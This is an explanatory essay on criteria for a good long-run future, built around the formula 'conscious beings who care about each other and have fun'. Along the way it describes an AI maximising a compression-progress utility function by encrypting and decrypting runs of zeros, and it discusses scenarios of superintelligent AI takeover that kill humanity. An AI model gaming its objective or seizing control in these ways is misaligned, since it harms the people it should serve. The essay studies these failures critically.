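# Broad criteria for a good long-run future: conscious beings who care about each other and have fun

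## The formula, its origin, and how such a criterion is tested

A criterion for a good long-run future is a condition that separates acceptable futures from unacceptable ones. Such criteria matter most to longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. Nobody can describe daily life a million years from now, but people can still hold views about what would make it worth bringing about. One proposed criterion is that the future should contain conscious beings who care about each other and are having fun.

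The formula does not mention human beings, bodies, planets, governments or population size. Someone who adopts it accepts a future of five-eyed creatures or of minds running on computers, and rejects a galaxy full of busy machinery in which nobody feels anything. To be any good, the formula has to meet two competing demands: it should be specific enough to rule out bad futures and general enough to allow good ones that nobody has yet imagined.

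### Where the wording comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human rationality, has expressed versions of this idea since at least 2009, when he listed three human qualities, "sympathy, boredom and consciousness". He called the exercise a fool's errand because human nature is complicated and nobody knows how removing one emotion would change the rest. But he claimed that losing any one of the three would eliminate most of the future's expected value (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). He also claimed that humans might want to be friends with an alien species that had independently evolved just these qualities.

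The claim about loss implies that each quality is close to necessary. The remark about aliens implies that the three together are close to sufficient, but only for friendship, which is a lower bar than a good future, and Yudkowsky hedged even that with a "might". A critic can challenge necessity by looking for a good future that lacks, say, sympathy, and sufficiency by looking for conscious, sympathetic, easily bored beings whose existence is bad. Counterexamples to sufficiency are easy to find, because a creature can have all three qualities and be miserable. Boredom is on the list as a guard against endless repetition, not as a desirable state. The 2009 list describes what minds should be like but does not yet describe a world that has gone well.

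Later versions add enjoyment. In early 2023, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, hosts of the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, held a question session with Yudkowsky. Adams ended it by asking him to suppose that humanity was still alive in a hundred years and explain how. In the published *Transcript* of the session, Yudkowsky's happy future consists of "beings of light having lots of fun" in a computing fabric that runs on the Sun's power. He thought people might be sentimental enough to clear the humans off the Earth and keep the planet as a park. He also doubted that it would be ethical to have ordinary human children once transhuman children were an option, but admitted that friends of his strongly disagree. His answer includes fun and makes the human body optional, but it doesn't address how the beings of light treat one another.

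The wording nearest to the three-part formula dates from 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that superhuman AI, built with anything like present methods, would kill everyone. *Losing the Future*, a page of its online supplement, discusses what would come afterwards. Near the end of the page, they hope for galaxies "full of entities who care about one another, having fun". That sentence doesn't mention consciousness, but an earlier one does, where they predict that human beings, if they last long enough, would choose a future containing consciousness, people who care about other people, and happiness. Together, the two sentences contain all three parts of the formula.

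Yudkowsky and Soares may have thought that fun already implies consciousness, since a thing that feels nothing cannot enjoy itself. But a reader could take "fun" to mean only playful behaviour. The explicit requirement of consciousness excludes unfeeling machines that play games with one another and look after one another's hardware, which would otherwise qualify under that reading.

The supplement also explains the reason for writing down such a formula. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the main reason to expect any particular feature of minds in the distant future is that something wants it to be there. They compare this to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, which would have played no better if its makers had replaced its estimates of the chance of winning with pleasure and pain. They guess that a superintelligence could likewise rearrange the universe perfectly well without consciousness.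 They put the chance that a superintelligence would end up caring about consciousness at "significantly less than" 50 percent, and the chance that it would care about happy experience lower still, though they would not be shocked to see it happen.

A reader can reject that whole forecast and still accept the formula, because what a good future contains does not depend on how likely machines are to produce one. The forecast does help explain why the formula is so short. It was written with a particular failure in mind, and very few words are needed to distinguish that failure from a good future. In the failed future, shells around the stars collect all their energy across a region of space thousands of light years wide, "and nobody and nothing is happy about this".

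*Cosmopolitan values don't come free* expresses the hope that AI systems will care about "sentience and people everywhere, however alien they may be", and about those people's success in achieving their own strange desires. The standpoint is cosmopolitan, meaning that it welcomes minds and ways of life very unlike our own. The three-part formula is just as open, but it includes enjoyment rather than the fulfilment of desires, and a being may get exactly what it wanted and take no pleasure in it.

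*Should The Future Be Human?* starts from a bad future, in which an AI turns everything into paperclips. The AI is not conscious, makes no art, cares nothing for philosophy, builds no monuments, and does research only to improve its paperclip technology. The example is persuasive because that future fails on every item at once, but it is too vague as a criterion because it doesn't settle whether an acceptable future needs all of these things or just one. Few people would call it a catastrophe if a conscious, affectionate and contented population never built monuments. The essay places the likely outcome somewhere between the paperclip story and another one, and allows that this outcome could be either "catastrophic" or "basically fine". The three-part formula is firmer because it requires all three of its conditions together, so it could be shown to be wrong.

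### What the clauses are supposed to name

The formula is a list of intrinsic goods, which are worth having for their own sake. Friendship is a plausible example. Instrumental goods, such as money, are worth having for what they lead to. Yudkowsky and Soares use the phrase "terminal preference" for wanting something, such as happiness, for itself and not as a means to something else.

The distinction matters because means are replaceable. A civilisation might keep its workers happy only because happy workers produce more, and that happiness would last only until somebody found a cheaper kind of worker. A criterion based on instrumental goods, such as abundant energy or rapid science, has a related weakness, because it can still be met after the ends those goods served are gone. The stars inside their shells supply far more energy than any human society has had, yet that future is still the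 one Yudkowsky and Soares most want to avoid.

This does not mean that a criterion has to list every intrinsic good. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* warns that humanity cares about many things beyond consciousness and happiness, and asks for "full lives", variety, and a happiness tied to the events of a life instead of a drugged stupor. The short version mentions none of these. Its defenders can reply that "having fun" was meant to cover them, or that a world with the three listed goods would very probably contain the others as well. On the first reply, people who did not write the formula may read "fun" more narrowly and apply it wrongly. The second relies on a correlation that could fail.

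### Two kinds of error

A criterion can go wrong in two ways. It is too general if a bad future satisfies it (a wrongly accepted future), and too specific if a good future fails it (a wrongly rejected future). A diagnostic test can go wrong in the same two ways, by flagging a healthy patient or missing a sick one.

The criterion "conscious beings exist" is far too general, because a world of prisoners in constant pain satisfies it. The criterion "human beings with two eyes live happily on Earth" excludes contented descendants with five eyes and everyone who has moved to another star. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they hardly care whether the inhabitants of the far future have two eyes or five. On that view, the second criterion rejects these futures for reasons unrelated to their value.

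To say that the criterion wrongly accepts a future, we need some way of judging that future apart from the criterion. Philosophers face the same problem when they test moral principles. They compare a principle with their considered judgements about particular cases, and when the two conflict, they may revise either. If a future passes the formula but still looks bad, we can drop the formula, add a clause, or decide that the future only seemed bad because it was unfamiliar. Someone who recoils from beings of light in a computing fabric should at least ask whether the formula is at fault or the future is merely unfamiliar. People with different values will also disagree about which futures the criterion wrongly accepts. A hedonist, who thinks pleasure is the only intrinsic good, will find fewer bad futures among those that pass than someone who also values knowledge or achievement.

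Testing by examples also tends to reveal where a criterion is too broad more easily than where it is too narrow. A critic can construct bad futures that satisfy the criterion by looking for loopholes in its wording, but can't use good futures that nobody has imagined as test cases. A writer who patches every loophole as it turns up will therefore drift towards longer and narrower criteria without noticing the good futures they exclude. A partial remedy is to ask, for each clause, whether beings who lacked that one thing could still live well. This guides the search for wrongly excluded futures, though it may still miss the most surprising ones.

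The drift towards narrowness has a simple logical basis. Adding a clause to a criterion with "and" can only shrink the set of futures that pass or leave it unchanged. The new clause may exclude futures that were wrongly accepted, but it cannot admit any that were wrongly rejected, and it may wrongly reject more.

### A worked example

An invented example makes the trade-off exact. Suppose that there are 100 possible futures, all equally likely, and that 20 of them are good. Three people propose criteria of different lengths, with these results:

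| Criterion | Futures that pass | Good futures that pass | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clause | 50 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Three clauses | 24 | 18 | 6 | 2 |
| Ten clauses | 8 | 8 | 0 | 12 |

If the criterion has one clause, every good future passes, but a future that passes is more likely to be bad than good. With three clauses, 90 percent of good futures pass, and 75 percent of the futures that pass are good. With ten, every future that passes is good, but more than half of the good futures fail.

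Which criterion is best depends on how bad each error is. If a wrong rejection does 1 unit of harm and a wrong acceptance does *w* units, the total harm is 30*w* for one clause, 6*w* + 2 for three clauses, and 12 for ten. Three clauses do less harm than one when 6*w* + 2 < 30*w*, or *w* > 1/12. They do less harm than ten when 6*w* + 2 < 12, or *w* < 5/3. The three-clause criterion is therefore the best of the three when *w* is between 1/12 and 5/3. If the two errors are equally bad (*w* = 1), the totals are 30, 8 and 12.

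The upper limit is low, which is a problem for short formulas. Many people would say that letting in a bad future is at least twice as serious as shutting out a good one, and at *w* = 2 the three-clause criterion has a weighted error of 14, against 12 for the ten-clause one. The case for a high *w* is strongest where rejecting one good future still leaves others open, because little is lost. It is weaker if a rejection means that a whole civilisation permanently forbids some worthwhile way of living. A single *w* also hides large differences among bad futures. Some are empty or dull, and others contain suffering on an enormous scale, so a more careful version would give each future its own weight and, if the futures are not assumed to be equally likely, its own probability.

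The example also favors long criteria because its seven extra clauses remove every remaining bad future. In practice, people often add clauses out of habit. Suppose somebody adds "and have two eyes" to the three-clause criterion, and half of the good futures that pass and half of the bad ones have two-eyed inhabitants. The addition removes 3 bad futures and 9 good ones, so it is worth making only if *w* is greater than 3. In general, a clause is worth adding when *w* times the number of bad futures it removes exceeds the number of good futures it removes. On this account, brevity has no value in itself, and a short formula is the right choice when nobody can think of another clause that meets this condition.

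### Filter and target

This counting assumes that futures arise for reasons unconnected with the criterion. History, politics and the choices of many people produce a future, and the criterion serves as a filter to check it. An agent could instead use the criterion as a target to satisfy or maximise, and wording that works well as a filter can be disastrous when used this way.

Restaurants illustrate the difference. A visitor to an unfamiliar town who avoids empty restaurants will usually eat reasonably well, because good food attracts customers. Suppose the town then starts paying owners for each occupied seat. Some owners will improve the cooking, but the cheapest way to fill a room may be to let people sit there for free. A full restaurant no longer indicates good food, because the owners are now trying to fill seats directly.

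The same thing happens to the 24 futures that satisfy the three-clause criterion. Six of them are bad, so a random choice among the 24 has a 25 percent chance of producing a bad one. Now suppose an agent that cares only about passing the test chooses the qualifying future that takes the least effort. If one of the bad futures takes 1 unit of effort and the other 23 futures take 10 each, the agent picks the bad one every time, and the probability rises to 100 percent. Removing the other five bad futures would not help. When the criterion is used as a target, the outcome depends on whether the qualifying future that takes the least effort is good, not on the share of qualifying futures that are good.

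If the agent treats the criterion as a quantity to increase, it will look for the most extreme future instead of the one that is easiest to achieve. Yudkowsky and Soares describe what an AI that valued happiness and little else could create: galaxies covered with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, each feeling as much of it as possible, forever. Such a future contains consciousness and more pleasure than any other arrangement of the same matter, but they call it a tragedy compared with the more complex and diverse happy future that could have existed. A hedonist would disagree. For everyone else, the example shows that a criterion can work tolerably among ordinary futures, where happy beings mostly also have friends and projects, and still select something very strange when an agent maximizes it.

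Even the ten-clause criterion, which wrongly accepted none of the 100 test futures, would be an unsafe target for a powerful agent. The test covered futures that history might plausibly produce, but a powerful agent can build arrangements so improbable that no one would have thought to include them. A single bad arrangement that met all ten conditions would be enough to make the criterion unsafe.

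Yudkowsky and Soares mostly use their own wording to rule out bad futures. They say they are unsure what a good long-term future looks like, but not so unsure that they "can't see a wasteland for what it is". Their hope for the galaxies does express an aim, but people usually keep their other values while pursuing an aim. An agent whose only goal was the formula would have no reason to stop if its plan led to tiny identical brains, but humans trying to create a world of caring, conscious, happy beings probably would stop, because they would notice that something they wanted was missing.

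An objection to the formula should therefore specify whether it applies to the formula as a target or as a filter. A single bizarre future that satisfies all three clauses is a serious problem for the target, even if that future would be unlikely in the ordinary course of history. The same example counts against the filter only in proportion to the chance that the future will come about. That chance depends on who is producing the futures. If the people or machines producing them benefit from passing the filter, they have a reason to search for its loopholes, and the filter begins to function as a target.

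## Why experience and relationships, and not intelligence, complexity or satisfied wishes

People have proposed simpler, single-property criteria in place of the three-part formula, such as whether intelligence continues, whether the universe grows more complex, or whether those who exist get what they want. Much of their appeal is that they are at least as open to strange minds as the formula is. But almost nobody would choose some of the futures that meet these criteria, and those cases help explain why the formula includes experience and relationships.

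### The continuation of intelligence

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training machines by reward), has asked people to imagine that AI systems refuse to cooperate, take over and kill everyone. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, another page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares quote his response: "is it so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". Sutton pointed out that humans had many predecessors and called it arrogant to think our own form should last forever. The same page repeats a *New York Times* account of an argument between Elon Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Page said many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favors humans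 over digital life.

If an earlier human species could have halted evolution to preserve itself, we would probably think that doing so was a mistake. This example shows that a good successor need not look like us. But our predecessors passed on many things besides intelligence, including the ability to enjoy food and to love children, and we can't tell from the example which of these made the succession good.

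To find out which properties matter, we have to imagine them separately. Intelligence here means skill at reaching goals, and LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* states the common view among writers on AI risk that a system's values can vary freely however intelligent it is. If so, a highly intelligent civilisation could meet the criterion while doing nothing but making paperclips, or while its members were in constant agony. If more intelligence is always better, both of these civilisations would be better than a world of affectionate, playful creatures about as clever as seven-year-old children.

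A defender can reply that the successors would surely be conscious. One commenter on *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if machines turn out to be conscious and have moral value like ours, it is far from clear that their gradually replacing us would be a nightmare. This is a much better argument than Sutton's, but it relies on the machines' consciousness and moral value, and hardly at all on their intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of this argument. They say that humanity should build superintelligence someday and that they care about minds whose values are nothing like their own. But they object to killing everyone who is in the way, and they doubt that the first superintelligence would fill the universe with flourishing minds of any kind.

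### Complexity

Complexity is not what makes a future good, though many valuable things are complex. Rainforests, cities, symphonies and friendships are all complicated, while a future full of paperclips would be monotonous.

Soares wrote a parable against this idea in 2023. Some AI engineers are talking while one of them turns up the computing power on a language model. Somebody says that the AI won't be monomaniacal. A colleague replies that humans would look monomaniacal to a machine that wanted titanium cubes, because they would turn galaxy after galaxy into happy civilisations and not use even one for cubes. The different lives in those civilisations would all look about the same to the machine. Later, the engineer takes it as good news that simple values seem implausible for the AI, "because I value complexity".

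At that moment the model becomes superintelligent. It burns every human for fuel, dismantles other stars, including those of young alien civilisations, and fills the galaxies with puppet shows in which vaguely human figures perform strange dances. The puppets never repeat themselves or each other, and small changes in their surroundings alter what they say, so the shows are complex in the technical sense. But nobody is watching them, and the AI, which never had feelings, had itself taken apart long ago.

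The remark about titanium cubes is a stronger objection to the complexity criterion than the puppet example, because it shows that how much variety a world contains depends on which differences we count. A wedding and a funeral are very different to a human being but nearly identical to something that counts only cubes. A billion distinct puppet speeches may differ in no way that a human being would care about. Anyone who uses complexity as a criterion therefore has to first decide which differences matter, and that decision largely determines which futures meet the criterion.

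A mathematical definition of complexity avoids this choice but gives a worse answer. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million digits of pi have low complexity, because a short program can calculate them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list of results can print them. By this measure, a universe of random static is more complex than any civilisation of the same size.

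The LessWrong Wiki uses the same measure to make a different point, that human *values* have high Kolmogorov complexity. A full description of what people care about would be very long, but this doesn't imply that they want the world to be as complicated as possible. A person with complicated values may want a quiet afternoon. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Complexity based moral values* compares complexity in morality to consistency in belief. True beliefs are consistent, but someone may make her beliefs consistent by changing a true one to fit a false one. Similarly, the things humans value tend to be complex, but making the world more complex may not produce anything they value.

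### Compression

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has a theory that avoids the problem of random static. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he argues that data interests an observer while the observer is learning to predict or compress it better. Random static is boring because nobody can learn to compress it, and a familiar tune is boring because there is nothing left to learn. Compression progress is the number of bits of storage that learning saves, and the faster it comes, the more interesting the data is. For example, an astronomer who discovers the law behind a long table of planetary positions can replace the table with the law and a few starting values. Schmidhuber applies the same account to infants, mathematicians, composers and comedians.

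This may well be right as an explanation of curiosity, but Schmidhuber went further in a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The talk was titled *Compression Progress: The Algorithmic Principle Behind Curiosity, Creativity, Art, Science, Music, Humor* (The New Atlantis, 2009). According to *Unforeseen maximum*, an encyclopedia entry on a difficulty in designing AI goals, he proposed gains in the compression of sensory data as the best and most moral utility function for an AI. (A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes, and the AI tries to get the highest score.) He expected such an AI to do science and make art.

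Yudkowsky objected from the audience that the AI could score highly much more easily by building a device that encrypts a long run of zeros with a secret key, shows the AI the result, and then reveals the key. If each run is a million bits long, the encrypted version looks random, so the AI needs about a million bits to store it. Once the AI has the key, it can replace the whole run with the key and a short program, perhaps 2,000 bits in all, for a gain of about 998,000 bits. The device then picks a new key and repeats the process as many times a second as the hardware allows, which is faster than any scientist can discover laws of nature.

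The encrypted zeros also meet Schmidhuber's own conditions. He wanted non-random data whose regularity the observer did not yet know, and a run of zeros is as regular as data can be. He could exclude encrypted zeros as arbitrary, but he would then need a definition of "arbitrary" that excludes every similar trick. The more recent definition by Schmidhuber and Herrmann, in *Position*, does not exclude the zeros either. It defines interestingness as the compression progress that an observer can expect from further engagement, and an AI that knows the key is coming can expect a great deal.

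*Unforeseen maximum* traces the mistake to the options that Schmidhuber considered. Art and science scored best among those by his criterion, and he also thought them good. A powerful AI has more options, and one of them scores far higher by the criterion and far lower by Schmidhuber's own judgement. The criterion would work better as a filter, because in human history people have mostly made rapid compression progress through study and art. It would still have a serious gap, because the observer doesn't have to feel anything. Schmidhuber applies the theory to artificial systems going back to 1990.

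### Satisfied wishes

A criterion based on preferences accepts a future if the beings in it get what they want. *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* expresses a similar hope, that strange people will achieve their own strange desires. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay on how hard it would be to reach a very good future, describes a liberal version in which what matters is that people get to live the lives they want. On this version, abundance and individual freedom should be enough. A great attraction of the preference criterion is that nobody today has to decide whether, for example, silence is good for a future species that prefers it to company.

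The standard counterexample to the view that satisfied wishes make a future good is a machine that wants only paperclips and gets them. In the usual version it kills humanity first, so a defender can reply that billions of people wanted to live and did not get their wish. We can avoid this reply by putting the machine in a galaxy where nothing has ever lived. There it turns every planet into paperclips without frustrating anyone, and every preference in the galaxy is satisfied, which no human society has come close to achieving.

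The criterion also doesn't specify how wishes and the world come to match. One can change the world to fit the wishes or change the wishes to fit the world, and changing the wishes is far easier for anybody who can design minds. A designer could fill a computer with minds whose only wish is that a certain pebble stay where it is, and all their wishes would be satisfied as long as nothing moved the pebble.

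Defenders have tried to fix this problem in several ways. They can count only the preferences of conscious beings, but the machine could be conscious, want its paperclips, and feel neither pleasure nor relief when it gets them. They can count only the preferences that a being would keep after careful reflection, but something built to want paperclips might still want them after long reflection. Or they can ask whether a being is satisfied with its life as a whole. *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, argues that theories of this kind are really desire theories about one's life overall. If that is right, a mind designed to be content with any life raises the same problem as the pebble.

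Wishes can still matter on this view. Yudkowsky and Soares can imagine a diverse civilisation that one day chooses, with suitable safeguards, to create a few minds that value neither variety nor sentience, because such minds might add something interesting. They oppose giving any such mind absolute power. A mind that cared only about paperclips would be harmless as one eccentric among many neighbours, and those neighbours would make that world worth having.

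### Three theories of wellbeing

The puppet shows and the paperclip galaxy contain no one who enjoys anything or loves anyone, and adding such people would improve both enormously. This is a reason to suspect that experience and relationships are what was missing. A more general argument starts from theories of wellbeing, which are accounts of which things are "in themselves of ultimate benefit or harm to a person" (Heathwood, *Happiness and Well-Being*). Philosophers usually distinguish three such theories.

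Hedonists hold that how well a life goes depends only on how much pleasure and suffering it contains. Preference theorists hold that a life goes well when the person gets what she wants. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. Most also put pleasure on the list.

When a woman enjoys an evening with old friends that she had looked forward to for weeks, hedonists would say it was good for her because she enjoyed it, preference theorists because she got what she wanted, and objective list theorists because friendship is on nearly all of their lists. Someone who is unsure which theory is correct can therefore still be fairly confident that the evening was good for her. Using enjoyed relationships as a criterion avoids taking sides in this dispute, which has gone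 on for more than two thousand years.

The agreement has exceptions even today. Two friends may enjoy tormenting a third person, and some list theorists would deny that this friendship or this pleasure is good for them. A hermit may want to be left alone. But Moorhouse and MacAskill say that the three theories give fairly similar advice on how to help people, because money, education and health are useful for almost anything a person might want, and the objective goods that people claim to want mostly improve their experiences too.

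Moorhouse and MacAskill call this agreement a contingent fact about our world. An advanced civilisation could design beings in whom pleasure, wanting and friendship come apart:

| Being | Hedonism | Preference theory | Objective list theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman enjoying an evening with friends she wanted to see | Good | Good | Good |
| A designed mind in permanent bliss, with no wants, friends or knowledge | Very good | Of no value | Of little value |
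| A mind that wants paperclips, gets them and feels nothing | Of no value | Very good | Of no value |
| A mind with friends and knowledge that it neither wants nor enjoys | Of no value | Of no value | Good |

The bliss in the second row resembles what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "happiness machines", which lack meaningful autonomy and growth. On an objective list theory, a future full of these machines could lose almost everything of value. If experience is all that matters, a civilisation of friends, scholars and artists wastes resources that could have supported happiness machines. So the theories agree that the evening with friends is good, but disagree about whether it is close to the best use of the available matter and energy.

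How much this weakens the argument depends on how far short the evening falls. Suppose somebody divides her confidence among the three theories, and a future designed to suit one theory scores 1 by that theory and 0 by the other two. Its expected score is then her confidence in that theory. A future of enjoyed relationships that scores *f* by all three has an expected score of *f*, so it is the better choice whenever *f* is larger than her confidence in her favorite theory. With equal confidence in all three, *f* has to exceed one third. If happiness machines could be a thousand times better than any friendship by hedonism's standard, relationships score very low on that theory and the compromise looks poor. The calculation also assumes that scores on different theories can be put on a common scale, which many philosophers doubt.

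The agreement therefore supports using the formula to avoid worthless futures more than to find the best one. A future of conscious beings who care about each other and have fun is unlikely to be worthless whichever theory is right, but finding the best possible future still requires choosing between the theories.

### Moore's ideal

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore gave a reason for valuing enjoyed relationships that does not depend on the three theories agreeing. In the last chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he tried to work out which things are good in themselves by imagining each one existing entirely alone and asking whether its existence would be good. He concluded that the most valuable things we know or can imagine are certain states of consciousness, which he described roughly as "the pleasures of human intercourse and the enjoyment of beautiful objects". By intercourse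 he meant company and affection.

Moore thought that the value of a whole could differ greatly from the sum of the values of its parts, and he called such wholes organic unities. A painting locked forever in a dark vault has little or no value, and the same is true of awareness with nothing worthwhile to be aware of. But when somebody looks at the painting and enjoys its beauty, the whole is very good. He gave a similar account of affection, in which one person appreciates admirable qualities in another. He also thought it far better for the loved person to exist than for somebody merely to believe that she does.

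This answers the problem of designed minds in a way that the overlap argument can't. The beings in the last three rows of the table each have only one of pleasure, a satisfied want, and friendship with knowledge. If Moore is right, they look disappointing because most of the value comes from the combination. Someone who accepts this can prefer the evening with friends to any amount of bliss without first settling which theory of wellbeing is correct. Fanciullo (2020), in a doctoral dissertation at Arizona State University, reaches a related position starting from hedonism. One amended form of hedonism in the dissertation, "objective hedonism", adds that the objective worth of what a person enjoys also affects how good the enjoyment is for her. Two equally intense pleasures can then differ in value if one comes from a friend's company and the other from staring at a wall.

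Moore's ideal is closely related to the three-part formula, whether or not it influenced the formula. He described it in 1903, when nobody was worrying about superintelligence, so it is evidence that the formula is more than a reaction to stories about paperclips. But Moore's ideal involves taking pleasure *in* another person, while the formula would also be met by beings who care about each other and have all their fun alone. Moore also includes beauty, which the formula leaves out. And his method relies on asking oneself what seems good and trusting the answer, so his conclusion that friends and art are the best things in life may only reflect his circumstances as a comfortable Cambridge academic.

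### What philosophers and the public say

A survey can at least show how widely a judgement is shared. In 2020, PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, invited 7,685 academic philosophers to answer questions about their views, and 1,785 of them completed the survey. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* include a question on wellbeing, which 967 philosophers answered:

| Theory of wellbeing | Accept or lean towards it | Endorse it and no other listed answer |
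|---|---|---|
| Objective list | 53.2% | 50.0% |
| Desire satisfaction | 18.6% | 15.1% |
| Hedonism or experientialism | 12.7% | 10.1% |

Another 24.8 percent gave some other answer. With these included, the first column adds up to more than 100 percent because respondents could endorse several views.

The figures count against any criterion based on pleasure alone or satisfied desires alone, since most of these philosophers accept neither theory. They support the formula less directly, because philosophers who chose "objective list" did not have to say what was on their lists, which might include knowledge and virtue but not fun. The question was also about what is good for a person, and a future might be better or worse for reasons unrelated to anyone's wellbeing, such as the survival of wild places. The respondents do not represent humanity, either. Most worked in English-speaking countries,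 and about four in five identified with the analytic tradition, which dominates philosophy departments there.

Psychologists have studied a different question, which is what people want a future society to be like. In *Collective futures*, Bain, Hornsey and colleagues (2013) asked a total of 595 people across eight studies to imagine society in 2050 after some change. In one study, the world had limited climate change. In two others, governments had relaxed abortion laws or legalised marijuana, and in the remaining five, various religious groups had become more powerful. Participants rated how this society would differ from today's in crime, inequality, education and technology, in its people's warmth, competence and morality, and in their values. The researchers compared these ratings with participants' current attitudes and intentions, such as willingness to act on climate change or to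 vote for a Muslim politician.

Benevolence, meaning how warm and moral people would be, was the only dimension linked to people's attitudes in every context once the researchers had taken the others into account. In an interview for Raw Story's *Scientists find visions of a benevolent future society motivate reform* (2013), the psychologist Paul Bain said that other dimensions mattered in particular contexts: technological progress when people thought about climate change, and crime when they thought about marijuana. He added that the finding "cuts both ways", because opponents of legal marijuana can turn people against it by persuading them that it would make society colder.

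This is better evidence for "care about each other" than anything in the PhilPapers survey, but the eight studies were small, with 595 participants in total, or about 74 each. The results are correlations, so people may have imagined a kinder society because they already wanted marijuana to be legal. The participants were also thinking about humans a few decades ahead, not about minds that somebody might design.

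In a later and much larger study, Bain, Milfont and other researchers gathered data from 6,196 people in 24 countries on what motivated them to act on climate change. The belief that action would create a more moral and caring community was about as strongly related to acting as the belief that climate change is important. So was the belief that action would bring economic and scientific development. Both results held whether or not people were convinced that climate change is real, and political ideology, age and gender could not explain them. If such studies are a guide to what people hope for, people hope for kindness nearly everywhere and for progress at least some of the time. The formula includes kindness but not progress, and these studies offer no comparable support for including fun.

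### The goods that the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out more than progress. The American philosopher William Frankena listed many things that people have considered good in themselves, including affection, friendship, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, virtue, freedom, justice, achievement, peace and adventure. The formula explicitly covers only a few of these, and it is incomplete unless fun and care implicitly cover the rest.

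The claim that the formula covers other goods through fun is strongest for knowledge and achievement. Much of the best human fun consists of finding things out and doing difficult things well, so a population that was really enjoying itself would probably have scientists and mountaineers. But this makes knowledge valuable only as a source of fun. Under the formula, there would be no reason to object if a designer could produce the same enjoyment in minds that understood nothing. Anyone who thinks understanding the universe is good in itself will find that unacceptable. Beauty likewise counts only if somebody enjoys it, so a landscape that nobody will ever see has no value. Moore first argued that an unseen beautiful world is better than an unseen ugly one, but he later judged its value negligible next to that of people enjoying beauty.

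The criteria would have to cover autonomy and justice mainly through care. Someone who cares about her friends usually wants them to make their own choices and get their fair share. But affection can also be controlling. Parents who love their children decide a great deal for them, and a civilisation could treat some of its members as beloved children for thousands of years. People also care more about some people than others, so those who care deeply about one another may live alongside others who have far less. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future in which some people live short, natural lives and others live extraordinarily long and wonderful ones with enhanced or digital minds. Everyone in that future could be having fun, but Moorhouse and MacAskill say it could still be a moral catastrophe if inequality is bad in itself.

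Nature is the hardest case, because many of those who value it deny that its value depends on any mind's enjoyment or affection. On some environmentalist views that Moorhouse and MacAskill mention, spreading to other stars would be a catastrophe, and the only good outcome might be to keep most of the reachable universe as a permanent nature preserve. That position is extreme, but many philosophers reject the anthropocentric view that human beings are the sole source or measure of nature's value. Of the 890 who answered a PhilPapers survey question on environmental ethics, 50.7 percent accepted or leaned towards a non-anthropocentric view and 42.3 percent an anthropocentric one. A non-anthropocentric view can still rest on the welfare of animals, which the formula could partly accommodate, but the formula cannot accommodate value that a species of moss or an untouched valley has in itself.

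Whether to add a clause to the criterion depends on which futures it would exclude. In the earlier example of 100 possible futures, 6 bad ones and 18 good ones satisfied the three-clause criterion. Suppose that a clause requiring justice removed 3 of the bad futures and 1 of the good ones. It would be worth adding if accepting a bad future is more than a third as serious as rejecting a good one, which most people would grant. Suppose instead that a clause requiring wild nature removed 1 bad future and 6 good ones, such as a happy society that lives entirely inside computers. Adding it would be worthwhile only if accepting a bad future is more than six times as serious as rejecting a good one. These numbers are invented, but it is easier to imagine a good future without forests than a good future that is deeply unjust. The case for adding autonomy is nearly as strong as the case for justice,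 though a future of creatures with no more interest in self-government than dolphins might still be good. The case for knowledge is weaker than the case for justice and stronger than the case for wild nature. How strong it is depends on whether beings who play happily and understand almost nothing are living well or missing most of what life could offer.

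## What the word "conscious" excludes

A being is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel made this wording famous in a 1974 essay about bats. Presumably a bat feels something when it chases a moth by echo, while a thermostat feels nothing when it switches on the heating. Consciousness in this sense differs from intelligence and from self-knowledge. For example, a phone can detect that its battery is low, but hardly anybody thinks it feels anything when it does.

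The clause therefore excludes a future of unfeeling machinery, however many planets the machines settle or theorems they prove. It does not require consciousness to be common. Yudkowsky and Soares expect any consciousness that survives an AI takeover to be rare, but even one conscious village in a galaxy of unfeeling factories would satisfy the clause.

### Competition and the uninhabited society

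The philosopher Nick Bostrom described how such a future could come about without anybody wanting it. In a 2004 paper on the future of human evolution, he imagined people who exist as software and can copy and edit themselves. Their population can grow as fast as they can acquire computers, so the minds that earn the most soon outnumber the rest. Bostrom suggested that humour, play, music and other things people enjoy may have evolved partly as ways of showing off to mates and allies. Software minds could prove their quality using fewer resources, and would then have no competitive reason to keep these pleasures. In another of his scenarios, they hand over one mental task after another to specialised programs until no conscious mind remains.

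Ten years later, in his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described the end state as an uninhabited society, which he compared to a Disneyland without children. It has enormous wealth and structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but nobody to benefit from them.

Even a small handicap could have this effect. Suppose that unconscious workers multiply 1 percent faster per generation than conscious ones because they spend nothing on enjoyment. After 1,000 generations, the ratio of unconscious to conscious workers would be about 21,000 times higher. If the workers are software, a generation might last only an afternoon. Conscious workers with a head start or large savings would only delay this result.

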